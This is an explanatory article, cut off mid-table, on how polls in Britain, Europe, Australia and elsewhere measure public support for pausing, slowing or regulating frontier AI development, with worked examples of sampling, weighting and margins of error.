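# Public opinion outside the United States on pausing or slowing frontier AI development

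## What polls on pausing AI ask, and how they are made

Since 2023, polling companies in Britain, continental Europe, Canada, Australia and elsewhere have asked the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) development should slow down, pause, or wait until someone has shown it is safe. The proposals behind these questions concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and those that companies are building to surpass them. What the answers mean depends on the exact question, and the proposals have changed a good deal in three years.

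### From a six-month pause to a ban

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, brought the idea to a wide public. Its signatories, now more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the signatories said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". AI research in general would continue.

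Some critics thought a six-month pause was far too little. In March 2023, a writer in TIME declined to sign the open letter calling for one. The writer argued that six months was better than nothing, but that the real danger begins once AI exceeds human intelligence, and that nobody can calculate in advance where the thresholds lie.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes a halt with no time limit. Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 would stop until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The halt would cover any system that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. It would not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. PauseAI accepts that if researchers never learn to align the more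 powerful systems with human aims, governments should never allow them to be trained.

A condition can also determine when a pause starts. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, proposes a treaty that would pause development only once AI safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, has a different target: AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories call for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do so safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The prohibition is therefore conditional, although a signatory writing in Asia Times called it a global ban and distinguished it from the temporary pause proposed in 2023. A pollster who turns the statement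 into a question has to decide whether to keep the two conditions, because without them the proposal becomes a ban with no end date. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act before another warning shot.

Other campaigners talk about slowing AI development, but their demands differ. Team Human, in *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a 2026 campaign fronted by online video creators, asks for a "global slowdown through international agreements". The campaign also backs the demand that nobody build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree that it is safe, which goes further than a slowdown. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the United States government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. They want the option of slowing down, but did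 not ask for a pause now.

The institute behind the original letter now supports a mix of policies. In *Statement* (September 2026), its president, Anthony Aguirre, called for licensing, liability, the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets, and a halt to only the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI).

### Seven kinds of question

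Pollsters have turned this family of demands into questions of at least seven kinds. The examples below are invented.

| Kind | Example | What a "yes" expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | "Is AI developing too fast?" | A judgement about the present |
| Slowing | "Should AI development slow down?" | A wish for less speed, with no halt |
| Time-limited pause | "Should companies stop building more powerful AI for six months?" | A halt with a known end |
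| Conditional pause | "Should companies stop building more powerful AI until experts agree it is safe?" | A halt of unknown length |
| Ban | "Should the law forbid AI that is smarter than humans?" | A permanent limit on one kind of system |
| Regulation at the cost of speed | "Should government regulate AI even if progress is slower as a result?" | A ranking of rules above speed |
| Safety testing requirement | "Should developers have to pass an independent safety test before releasing an AI system?" | A hurdle before release |

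A person who holds one of these positions does not necessarily hold the weaker ones.

A respondent who thinks AI is moving too fast does not necessarily support a policy to slow it down. They may doubt that any government can do so, or fear that a rival country would carry on. PauseAI makes the second point too, arguing that no country or company can be expected to hold back for long on its own.

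Pausing AI development is also different from slowing it. A six-month halt followed by a return to full speed removes only 5% of a decade's working time, so someone who wants AI to become more capable gradually has little reason to prefer it. Someone else may favour a short pause to write safety rules but not want a lasting slowdown. The effect of a conditional pause depends almost entirely on who decides whether the condition has been met and how strict their standard is. Two respondents may both say yes to one when the first pictures a few months of checks and the second pictures a halt that lasts beyond their lifetime.

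A ban on smarter-than-human AI would not affect anything people use today, although it sounds like the most drastic item in the table. Companies could keep improving chatbots and medical software up to some limit, whereas a pause on frontier training would immediately stop work on the next model. A respondent can therefore consistently support the ban and oppose the six-month pause.

Asking whether people want regulation even if it slows AI development poses a trade-off, but a respondent who accepts slower development may still hope it won't be necessary. A testing requirement demands even less, because a developer may release a system as soon as it passes and may build the next one in the meantime. How much a requirement restricts developers depends largely on when the test takes place and how hard it is. Aguirre wants companies to guarantee safety both before development and before release.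 A licence required before development can prevent a system from being built, as a conditional pause can, but a check before release cannot. If nobody yet knows how to prove that a system is safe, requiring proof amounts to a halt. Few respondents will work this out in the seconds they spend on a poll question, which is a good reason not to count support for testing as either support for a pause or opposition to one.

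The word "AI" adds another difficulty. The proposals concern a handful of very large models, but most survey questions concern AI in general. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) found this in a review of the field that drew on a database of 189 opinion surveys. Some respondents connect AI with robots, and others will think of the assistant on their phone. YouGov's American question of April 2023 used YouGov's own wording, "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and did not specify which kinds.

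### Who answers, and who pays

Most polls now run over the internet. According to the British Polling Council's *A Quick Guide for Journalists* (2023), respondents usually come from a panel, a pool of people who have agreed in advance to answer questions and have told the polling company a good deal about themselves. The company invites a selection that resembles the country in age, sex and other traits. A probability sample instead picks respondents by chance alone, with everyone in the population having a known likelihood of selection. Among the studies in the database whose sampling method Dreksler and colleagues could determine, 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with some effort to make them representative, and 43% used online samples with no such effort. The database consists mainly of academic work, so these shares are only a rough guide to commercial polling.

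Pollsters correct some of the mismatch between sample and population by weighting. Suppose a sample is 40% men and 60% women, but the country is split evenly. Each man then counts as 1.25 respondents (50/40) and each woman as 0.83 (50/60). If half the men and 70% of the women favour a pause, the raw figure is 62% and the weighted figure is 60%. Weighting corrects only for traits that the pollster knows and uses. If people who join panels are more at ease with technology than others of the same age and sex, weighting by age and sex does not correct for that difference.

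"Don't know" answers matter more in polls on pausing AI than in polls on familiar subjects. Leaving them out can make a minority look like a majority. In an example from the British Polling Council, 30% of the sample have no view and 60% of the rest agree, which is only 42% of the whole sample. Many surveys never offer the option. Dreksler and colleagues found it in only 11% of the questions in their database. People without an opinion then have to produce one, and some do so readily. In a 2022 poll that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 12% of respondents claimed to know at least "a fair amount" about a politician the pollster had made up. Such guesses need not cancel out. One reason is acquiescence, the tendency to say yes when asked whether one agrees with something, which Full Fact describes in *How to spot misleading poll figures*.

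Net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against, is a convenient summary. It makes questions with different numbers of undecided people easier to compare, but it does not show how many there are. Results of 65% to 35% and 40% to 10% both give +30, though in the second case half of respondents took no side. It is best to have the percentages for and against as well.

The commissioner of a poll pays for it and usually helps to choose its questions. Dreksler and colleagues list surveys that YouGov ran with the campaign group ControlAI and with the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy organisation. *Reporting on Opinion Polls in the Mass Media* (Kohler, Cornesse and Lengfeld, 2026), a statement for the European Survey Research Association, advises great caution when a finding suits those who paid for it. One worry is that the questions are leading, and another is that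 striking results reach the press while dull ones go unpublished. British rules offer some protection. Under the Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure*, a member company must name the client and make the exact wording and full tables available within two working days of publication. It must also release any unpublished findings that cast doubt on the published ones. However, a client who publishes nothing may keep the whole poll private.

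A poll commissioned by a group with a stake in the result can still be accurate, but its wording is the first thing to check. For instance, a question that combines two proposals doesn't measure support for either one alone. Team Human cites a single American percentage for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence together, so readers can't tell how many people would support one without the other.

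### What the margin of error leaves out

Reports of polls often come with a margin of error. For a random sample of n people in which a share p gives some answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It is largest when opinion divides evenly, at p = 0.5. For 2,000 respondents this gives

1.96 × √(0.25/2,000) ≈ 0.022,

or about 2.2 percentage points either way. If a pollster drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated in this way would contain the true figure. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. Subgroups fare much worse: for 250 respondents aged under 25, say, the margin is 6.2 points. Net support is also less certain than either of its parts. With 55% in favour, 25% against and 20% undecided, the net figure of +30 has a margin of about 3.7 points in a sample of 2,000.

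The margin of error covers only random sampling error. The formula does not account for who joins panels, who ignores the invitation, how the question is worded or what came before it in the questionnaire. Kohler and colleagues point out that it does not strictly apply to panels of volunteers, and a larger sample of unrepresentative people may just magnify the bias. Dreksler and colleagues cite Pew Research Center research in which 4–7% of respondents from opt-in online sources gave bogus answers that leaned systematically towards the positive. If 5% of a sample says yes to everything and the rest divides evenly, the poll shows 52.5% in favour. That 2.5-point error is larger than the stated margin and always pushes the result towards yes.

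Elections provide a rough check on a poll's total error. Based on recent British general elections, the British Polling Council says a party's true support should fall within 4 points of a poll's estimate nine times in ten. For a random sample of 2,000, that margin would be about 1.8 points. No country has held a vote on pausing AI, so polls on the subject cannot be checked this way, and differences of three or four points between them deserve little weight.

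There are three competing explanations for differences of thirty or forty points between poll results. People may want AI development to slow down or pause. They may instead want rules and safety tests but no halt. Or most people may have no settled view, so their answers depend largely on how the question is worded.

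## The view that most people want AI development slowed or paused

Groups that campaign for a slowdown, such as ControlAI and PauseAI, largely take the polls at face value. They argue that majorities across political parties already want AI companies to slow down, and that governments lag behind their voters.

### The argument from public mandate

Supporters of this view argue that companies building frontier AI create dangers for everyone, including people who never use their products, and that people who face a danger that large should have a say in whether anybody takes the risk. They add that when pollsters ask, more people choose slowing or pausing than pressing ahead. They conclude that a government that restrained the companies would be doing what its citizens want, and that a government that refuses should explain why its judgment is better than theirs.

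A politician who worries about AI may still assume that supporting a pause would lose votes, or that only one side of politics would welcome it. Campaigners hope that polls showing support on both left and right will change such politicians' minds. ControlAI commissions its own polls.

The French AI safety group CeSIA makes this case in *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*. In a poll for CeSIA, OpinionWay found that only 8% of French people want to speed up AI development in France and Europe, while 42% want to slow it sharply or pause it temporarily. CeSIA stresses that this distrust crosses party lines, which is unusual in such a polarised country.

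The 8% of OpinionWay's sample who want faster AI development are weaker evidence of majority support for a slowdown than they look, because people content with the present pace also decline to speed up. Half the sample chose neither acceleration nor a sharp slowdown or pause. The 42% who chose a sharp slowdown or a pause are not a majority, even with those two demands combined, but they outnumber those who want acceleration by about five to one.

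Scholars who defend a moratorium on safety grounds don't strictly need majority support, because public opinion doesn't change whether a system is dangerous. It matters to their case when critics question a moratorium's legitimacy, for example by objecting that a few alarmed experts would be depriving everyone else of new medicines and higher incomes. The Statement on Superintelligence gives public opinion a larger role by making public buy-in a condition for lifting its prohibition. Developers would need public support to continue, so a poll could support the prohibition without showing the majority for stopping that campaigners need to claim a mandate.

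### Six countries in September 2026

A poll that no campaign group paid for is a good test of both arguments. The news organisation Politico commissioned it from Public First, a London polling company, which surveyed adults online in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States on 13–15 September 2026. Days earlier, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic in protest and the company's chief executive had called for a slower pace.

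*Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (Molotov, 2026), an overview from a Ukrainian news site, reports on a survey of more than 2,000 people in each country covered. Depending on the country, 45.1% to 50.8% said that AI is advanced enough and that further development should pause, while 30.6% to 39.8% wanted work on more powerful models to continue.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) paraphrases the two options respondents were given. One was that AI is "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, and the other was that they should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Because respondents chose between two positions, each with a reason attached, acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is offered, is unlikely to have inflated support for a pause.

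The pause option, however, combines satisfaction with today's AI and fear of developing it further, and a person can hold either view without the other. The choice also lacks a middle position, such as slower development or strict rules without a halt, and doesn't specify how long the pause would last or who would enforce it. People who prefer a middle position have to pick an answer that doesn't fit or pick neither. In France 18.3% took neither side, and in the United States 21% did.

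The French figures below come from Levy (2026), in *IA avancée*, a short second-hand digest, so its finer breakdowns deserve some caution.

| Answer | Six countries | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause further development | 45.1–50.8% | 48.3% | 48% |
| Continue development | 30.6–39.8% | 33.4% | 31% |
| AI is almost certain to destroy humanity | 12% (average) | 12.2% | 17% |
| Moderate risk that it will | 25.8% (average) | 26.6% | 26% |
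| At least a moderate risk | 55–65% | 62.3% | 63% |

*Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely than people in the other countries surveyed to see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. Americans stand out as more fearful, with 17% expecting near-certain destruction. The six-country average is 12%, which implies an average of about 11% in the other five countries.

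Campaigners can't use a poll about extinction risk as evidence of how many people want a pause. In France, the share who see at least a moderate risk of extinction is 14 percentage points higher than the share who want a pause, so at least 14% of respondents see such a risk but don't choose a pause. In the United States, the minimum is 15%. Some of these people may doubt that a pause would work, and others may think the benefits of AI justify a moderate risk.

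Public First also asked whether respondents would accept their country falling behind in return for more responsible and safer AI. The French split almost evenly, with 42.6% accepting this and 40.2% opposed. French men were much more likely than French women to oppose it (50.3% to 31%). In Britain and Canada, about 53% would accept falling behind, a larger share than chose a pause in any of the six countries. Accepting this trade-off does not necessarily mean supporting a pause, since a country can also fall behind because it regulates strictly without halting development.

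Some critics attribute the whole result to unfamiliarity with AI. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, told reporters that he saw a classic technology panic, in which people fear a technology before they have much experience with it. He expects the fear to fade as they gain that experience. The usage figures partly support him, since at least a third of adults in every country surveyed except Spain use AI rarely or never. But French 18- to 24-year-olds don't fit his explanation. Only 4.8% of them never use AI, yet 55.3% want a pause, the highest share of any age group. They may have other reasons to worry, such as their job prospects, but using AI has evidently not reassured them.

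### A lead without a majority

The margin of error in each country is about 2.2 points. When two independent samples are compared, the margins combine as squares:

√(2.2² + 2.2²) ≈ 3.1 points.

The highest and lowest shares for a pause are 5.7 points apart, so those two countries very probably differ. France is 3.2 points above the lowest, which only just exceeds the margin of error, and 2.5 points below the highest, which is within it.

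Even this test is too lenient when applied to all 15 pairs of the six countries. If opinion were identical everywhere, the chance that at least one pair would differ by over 3.1 points would be more than one in three. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons, which raises the margin on each difference to about 4.6 points. The gap between the two extremes still exceeds that margin, but France and the United States no longer differ reliably from any other country. At most four of the 15 pairs can differ reliably, so most of any ranking of the six countries would be noise.

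Public First did not establish a majority for a pause in any country it surveyed. In the country most favourable to a pause, the interval runs from 48.6% to 53%, so support may be below half. In the least favourable country, even the upper end of the interval, 47.3%, is below half.

In all six countries, more people wanted a pause than wanted to continue, which is a weaker claim than saying that most people wanted a pause. The lead was 14.9 points in France and 17 in the United States, each with a margin of error of about 3.8 points. The smallest lead consistent with the published ranges is 5.3 points (45.1 minus 39.8), with a margin of error of about 4, and would occur only if the same country had both the lowest support for a pause and the highest support for continuing. A campaigner could still claim a majority for a pause, of 59% in France and 61% in the United States, by leaving out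 everyone who took neither side.

The poll is worse for developers if they are the ones who need public support. The share of respondents who wanted development to continue was at most 39.8% in any country Public First polled, or 42% with the margin of error added. By the standard in the Statement on Superintelligence, developers therefore lack public buy-in in all of these countries. The Statement concerns only superintelligence, which is narrower than the "more powerful" AI in the poll, but people who oppose more powerful AI are unlikely to welcome superintelligence.

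How strong the mandate looks therefore depends heavily on which side needs a majority, and a poll can't settle that. Supporters of continued development can point out that nobody held a vote on the car or the internet, and that requiring public approval in advance would have blocked many useful inventions. Campaigners reply that the people who built cars and the internet were not warning that their products might kill everyone. About half of respondents in both France and the United States believe that AI leaders who give such warnings are sincere, while roughly a quarter regard the warnings as marketing.

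### How far support crosses party lines

In France, 55.8% of those who vote for the left-wing alliance Nouveau Front populaire want a pause, as do 50.6% of voters for the centrist Ensemble and 48.4% for the far-right Rassemblement national. Support is similar across these parties, but it falls short of a majority among Rassemblement national voters and is too close to 50% among Ensemble voters to tell. All three shares are above the national figure of 48.3%, so support must be lower among everyone else taken together, including supporters of other parties and people who don't vote.

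Americans divide more sharply by vote. Of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58% support a pause, compared with 44% of those who voted for Donald Trump. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 28% of Harris voters and 40% of Trump voters want development to continue. The lead for a pause is thus 30 points among Harris voters and four among Trump voters. If about 700 respondents voted for Trump, the margin of error on that four-point lead is nearly seven points, so Trump voters may be evenly split.

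The best evidence for majority support across parties comes from Germany. YouGov surveyed 2,161 eligible German voters on 11–14 September 2026 for a digital policy briefing from the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. According to the news agency epd's *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026), 64% favoured a temporary halt to developing especially powerful AI if experts seriously doubt that anyone can adequately control the risks. Another 20% were against, and 17% didn't know. Support was 72% among Green voters, 70% among Social Democrats, 67% for the Left, 63% for the conservative Union parties and 61% for the far-right AfD. Even if a party had only 150 voters in the sample, the margin of error would be about eight points, which would leave support above 50% in every party listed.

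Public First polled Germans on almost the same days and found at most 50.8% support for a pause, at least 13 points less than YouGov found. Much of that gap is probably due to YouGov's condition, because a German who trusts that experts have the risks under control can support a halt in case of serious doubt and still see no need for one today. Age seems a poor predictor of support for a pause, since support tended to rise with age in the YouGov poll but was highest among the youngest adults in the French sample.

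The charge that governments lag behind public opinion fits some better than others. Trump has rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins". Among his own voters, 44% want a pause and 40% don't. In Brussels, activists from PauseAI took their warnings to the European Parliament on 21 September. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission and the European Union's most prominent official, agrees with them at least in words. She backed slowing AI development in her annual speech to the same parliament.

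### When American figures stand for "the public"

Much of the polling that campaigners and journalists cite is American. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of American adults said AI is moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently. These majorities are larger than any in the Public First poll, which asked about a halt rather than speed.

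People who repeat such numbers sometimes leave out the country. Team Human uses an American percentage to support a global slowdown. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) refers to "the public" in its headline and "half of voters" in its summary, without naming a country in either. Landymore names Americans in the headline but then writes that "the public" believes what AI leaders are saying.

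American polls also differ widely, so any figure borrowed from them depends on which poll is used. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily suspend the development of advanced models and punish offenders with up to 20 years in prison. *Plus de 70 % des électeurs américains soutiennent un projet de loi*, an article on a French programming site, reports that more than 70% of American voters support it. Public First found that 48% of American adults supported a pause. The higher figure is for the whole bill, and the ban may be more popular than the suspension.

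Academic research has the same imbalance. Dreksler and colleagues focused their review on North America and Europe, particularly the United States and Britain, and warned against generalising from it because attitudes can vary considerably between regions. Citing this literature to show that humanity wants a moratorium would go well beyond the evidence.

In Public First's poll of six countries, 48% of Americans supported a pause. That is close to the middle of the range, so using the American figure for all six is only slightly misleading. American opinion is less representative in other ways. Americans are more likely than people in the other five countries, on average, to think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Their two main political camps are also 14 points apart on a pause, about twice the largest gap among the three French parties.

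## The view that people want rules, not a halt

When King's College London published a survey of British attitudes to AI in May 2026, Elena Simperl, who directs the college's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" and wants developers to do it better. An article in Social Europe, an online magazine, concluded from a poll of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries that people want rules rather than bans. Writing for the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic body, Calabrese says in *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* that Australians "don't want to pull the handbrake on innovation".

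Proponents of this view agree that people are worried. They argue that worried people want someone to make AI safe and would accept slower progress to achieve that. If they are right, a government that passed and enforced strict rules would give the public what it wants, even if companies kept building more powerful systems.

### The case for rules

AI use is widespread and growing. English, Posthofen and colleagues, researchers at YouGov, found that 33% of Britons used AI at least once a week in late 2025, for work or in their personal lives. By autumn 2026 the share was about half, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. The pollster Mandate, whose data the Social Europe article draws on, found that 65% of Spaniards use a chatbot every week, compared with 37% of Britons. Many people see benefits too. In a YouGov poll of nine Western countries, respondents were most positive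 about AI's effect on healthcare and everyday tasks. In Spain, 49% said the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, and 18% said the reverse.

People's use of AI tools is weaker evidence that they oppose a pause than it seems, because a pause on training more powerful models would leave today's tools running. Someone can rely on a chatbot every day and still not want a more powerful one.

The best argument for this view is probably that a halt wouldn't address some of the harms people fear. *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (Safe AI Campaign, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey in which Talbot Mills Research asked 2,010 Australians to name the biggest risk of AI in their own words. 22% mentioned lost jobs, 15% misinformation and deepfakes, 15% privacy, 11% crime and only 10% loss of control. Scammers and forgers already have the tools they need. A halt to further development wouldn't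 take those tools away, but rules on fraud or labelling might limit the damage. The argument is weaker for jobs, since the number of people who lose work presumably depends on how capable the next systems are.

Fear of losing control is also more common than that open question suggests. When Talbot Mills asked the same Australians about 17 specific worries, 68% were at least moderately concerned that AI could become conscious and escape human control, though this worry ranked 16th. In OpinionWay's French poll for CeSIA, 75% feared losing control of some AI systems and 78% worried that AI could help people design chemical or biological weapons. Rules might reduce those dangers, and not building the systems would reduce them too.

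In 2025, YouGov asked people in nine countries to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. An average of 61% chose nuclear war, 14% chose the bees dying out, and 13% chose robots or AI. That fits the view that most people don't regard AI as an emergency. But because respondents could pick only three causes, the results don't count anyone who was frightened of AI but thought three other causes were more likely.

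Some evidence also suggests that people judge AI by its consequences rather than wanting less of it regardless. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a spring 2024 survey of 11 countries that included scenarios about AI in the workplace. Demand for strict regulation was highest when jobs disappeared without any extra profit for the firms, and it fell sharply when new jobs appeared alongside the losses. People who just wanted less AI would have cared much less about the difference. Majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. Respondents in the six-country survey by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, put human rights first among the things such regulation should protect.

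### Regulation ahead of speed

The broadest evidence comes from YouGov, which surveyed seven EU countries from late September 2025 to launch its own monthly European poll. Respondents chose between a statement that prioritized "effective regulations" from governments, even if that meant slower progress in AI, and one that prioritized free development, "even if this means that the industry is less regulated". Because each statement includes a drawback, this is a fairer test than asking people whether they agree with regulation, although the word "effective" makes the first statement hard to object to.

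YouGov reported that a majority in every country surveyed, from 55% to 73%, put regulation first, while 11% to 20% preferred free development. English and colleagues give figures for individual countries, including some outside the EU where YouGov asked the same question.

| Country | Regulation first | Free development first | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Australia | 76% | 10% | 14% |
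| Spain | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Germany | 59% | 19% | 22% |
| Romania | 55% | 20% | 26% |

The "don't know" figures for Britain, Australia and Spain are what remains after subtracting the other two answers from the total. France, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland fall between Germany and Spain.

Much of the variation between countries comes from differences in how many people have no view. Support for regulation is 18 points higher in Spain than in Romania, but among respondents who picked a side, the gap is only 9 points (82% to 73%).

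The same pattern appears within Germany, where YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025) breaks down the answers by sex and party. Women seem less keen on regulation than men (56% to 62%), but 30% of women had no view, compared with 14% of men. Women were also much less likely to want free development (13% to 24%). The share putting regulation first ranged from 76% of Green voters to 52% of voters for the far-right AfD. Only 18% of AfD voters preferred free development, while 30% didn't know. YouGov found a similar spread in Romania, from 74% of voters for the liberal USR to 54% of voters for the far-right AUR, but 28% of AUR voters wanted free development.

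Spaniards are among the Europeans most favourable to AI and also among the most determined to regulate it, as Simperl's reading would predict. *Europeans are embracing AI, but still want tighter regulations* (Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz, 2025), published by Euronews, presents the results this way. "Embracing" overstates it, since only 8% to 12% in each country used AI daily for leisure or personal activities. The article also says that half of Spaniards expect AI to be good for economic growth, but YouGov reports that half expect it to be good for society and 39% expect it to be good for the economy.

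### Two directors, one British survey

Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK adults aged 16 or over from 16 to 29 April 2026 for King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Of these, 66% said that AI companies should be closely regulated even if this slows development. 53% backed government-guaranteed retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and the same share backed a tax on companies that replace workers with it. These last two measures help people cope with AI as it advances, and a public that expected or wanted a halt would have less use for them.

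Simperl went further and said that people want AI tools and "want more of them". That describes the employers and some of the students better than it does the public. Of the employers, 92% already used AI somewhere in their organisation, and 43% of students thought AI was positive for humanity. Only 24% of the public thought so, while 39% disagreed and 48% said they would rather avoid AI altogether. More people expected to use AI in future (43%) than did not (26%), but people can expect to use AI without wanting to.

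Duffy, Simperl and Cohen (2026) wrote the survey report together, but Bobby Duffy, who directs the college's Policy Institute, drew a different conclusion from it. He said the public's instinct was to "move more carefully" and that most people put regulation and protecting jobs ahead of fast adoption. Both directors can cite the 66% as support, because the question doesn't measure whether people mind the delay.

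Another British report gives more support to Duffy. For UK Compass' *What the UK public thinks about AI*, YouGov collected data in December 2025 from a sample equivalent to 2,774 adults. Of those surveyed, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, while 10% preferred voluntary guidelines for the industry. But 65% also said AI was developing too fast, and just 2% said it was too slow. UK Compass found people who were hopeful about AI and wanted the government to manage it mainly among ethnic minority respondents. Of the ethnic minority respondents, 80% had used AI tools, 30% were excited about AI and 79% wanted strong regulation, compared with 57%, 17% and 86% of white British respondents. Most Britons seem to want rules because they are uneasy, and few resemble the satisfied users in Simperl's account.

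### Accepting delay and wanting it

The three invented respondents below rank four outcomes: strict rules with no loss of speed, strict rules with some delay, free development under light rules, and a halt.

| Respondent | Ranking, from best to worst | Answer to YouGov |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts delay | Rules at full speed, rules with delay, free development, halt | Regulation first |
| Wants delay | Rules with delay, rules at full speed, free development, halt | Regulation first |
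| Wants a halt | Halt, rules with delay, rules at full speed, free development | Regulation first |

YouGov's question offers only two choices, rules with delay or unrestricted development. Someone who accepts delay, someone who wants it and someone who wants a halt would all choose the rules, despite disagreeing about almost everything that divides Simperl from the campaigners. To tell them apart, a pollster has to offer the same rules at two speeds of development, and a halt as a separate option.

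Minderoo's survey comes closest to separating the first two. Talbot Mills asked Australians to choose among three approaches. A balanced approach, which would protect people with clear rules "but still allow innovation", won with 53%. Strict rules that would limit risk "even if it slows innovation" got 36%, and minimal rules, which would leave matters to the market until problems arose, got 5%. Most people therefore chose protection when it was offered without a stated slowdown in innovation. We would expect this if people accept delay without wanting it, although the word "balanced" surely made that option more appealing.

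Talbot Mills then asked those who had chosen balance which way they leaned. With their answers included, 69% of the whole sample favoured strict rules and 22% minimal ones. By subtraction, about 33 of the 53 percentage points for balance came from people who leaned towards strict rules, and 17 from people who leaned towards minimal ones. Most people in the middle would therefore accept slower innovation if they couldn't have both. The overall result is fairly close to YouGov's 76% to 10% for Australia.

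However, the share choosing balance, the middle option, fell from 61% to 53% between August 2025 and January 2026, while the share choosing strict rules rose from 28% to 36%. Calabrese suggests that people may be losing patience. The article also says that most Australians think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, but the figure was 46%, less than a majority, and a third thought the benefits were greater.

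The same survey suggests that people can think AI is moving too fast without supporting rules that slow innovation. In January, 63% of Australians said the introduction of AI was moving too fast, including 52% of those who use it. Only 36% chose strict rules, the answer that accepted slower innovation, so at least 27% of the sample thought AI was moving too fast but didn't choose that answer. Some of them may have been thinking of AI's arrival in schools and offices, which a government could slow without affecting development in laboratories.

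### Surveys that never offered a pause

The second half of the view, that people do not want a halt, needs a survey in which respondents could have chosen one.

| Survey | Answers on regulation | Result | Pause among the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, seven EU countries | Regulation even if slower, or free development | 55–73% to 11–20% | No |
| King's College London | Close regulation even if development slows | 66% in favour | None reported |
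| Minderoo, Australia | Strict, balanced or minimal rules | 36%, 53% and 5% | No |
| Mandate, nine countries | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Respondents who wanted a halt had to choose regulation, the closest option available. Each majority for rules may therefore include people who would have preferred a halt. We can't tell from these surveys how many, so the results aren't evidence for or against public support for a pause.

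The Social Europe article has the least evidence for its conclusion. It reports no question about regulation, a pause or a ban, and relies instead on what people said about using AI and about its effects. In the United States 50% said that AI's effects on society were already negative, as did 46% in Britain, but only 35% in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know. People who haven't yet made up their minds about AI are unlikely to have ruled out halting it. The article also warns that a total ban would be bad politics, which is probably true, but a pause on frontier training is a much narrower proposal.

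YouGov has asked Germans about both rules and a halt, which allows a rough check of this view. In 2025, 59% put regulation ahead of speed, and a year later 64% backed a temporary halt if experts had serious doubts. If Germans liked rules but disliked halts, support for the halt should have been much lower. The five-point difference means little, because the questions differ in form and much happened in AI during the year between them. The condition on the halt matters more, because a halt that begins only when experts raise serious doubts works much like a strict safety rule, and someone who shares Simperl's outlook could support it.

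In the French poll for CeSIA, the same people answered both kinds of question. Asked what should guide AI above all, 62% said safety, rights and ethics, and 21% said performance and innovation. When it came to pace, 42% wanted to slow development sharply or pause it, so at least 20% of the sample put safety first without asking for either. The description "rules, not a halt" fits those people well. It can apply to at most 58% of the French, unless some of the 42% wanted only a slowdown. Simperl's claim that people aren't asking to slow down is wrong about all of the 42%.

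Nearly eight in ten of the same respondents supported international agreements to ban uses and capabilities of AI that threaten human life or fundamental rights. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore have favoured both such agreements and a sharp slowdown or pause.

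## Whether slowing is as popular as safety testing

If people want rules rather than a halt, safety rules should get clearly more support than slowing AI development. Comparing polls from different months and companies is a poor way to test this, because the samples, the news and the answer options all vary. Asking the same people about both proposals in one poll avoids most of these problems, and the best examples of such polls come from Britain.

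### Rules and slowing in October 2023

YouGov polled British voters for ControlAI on 18–19 October 2023, two weeks before an international summit on AI safety in England. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports support for and opposition to six policies.

| Policy | For | Against | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
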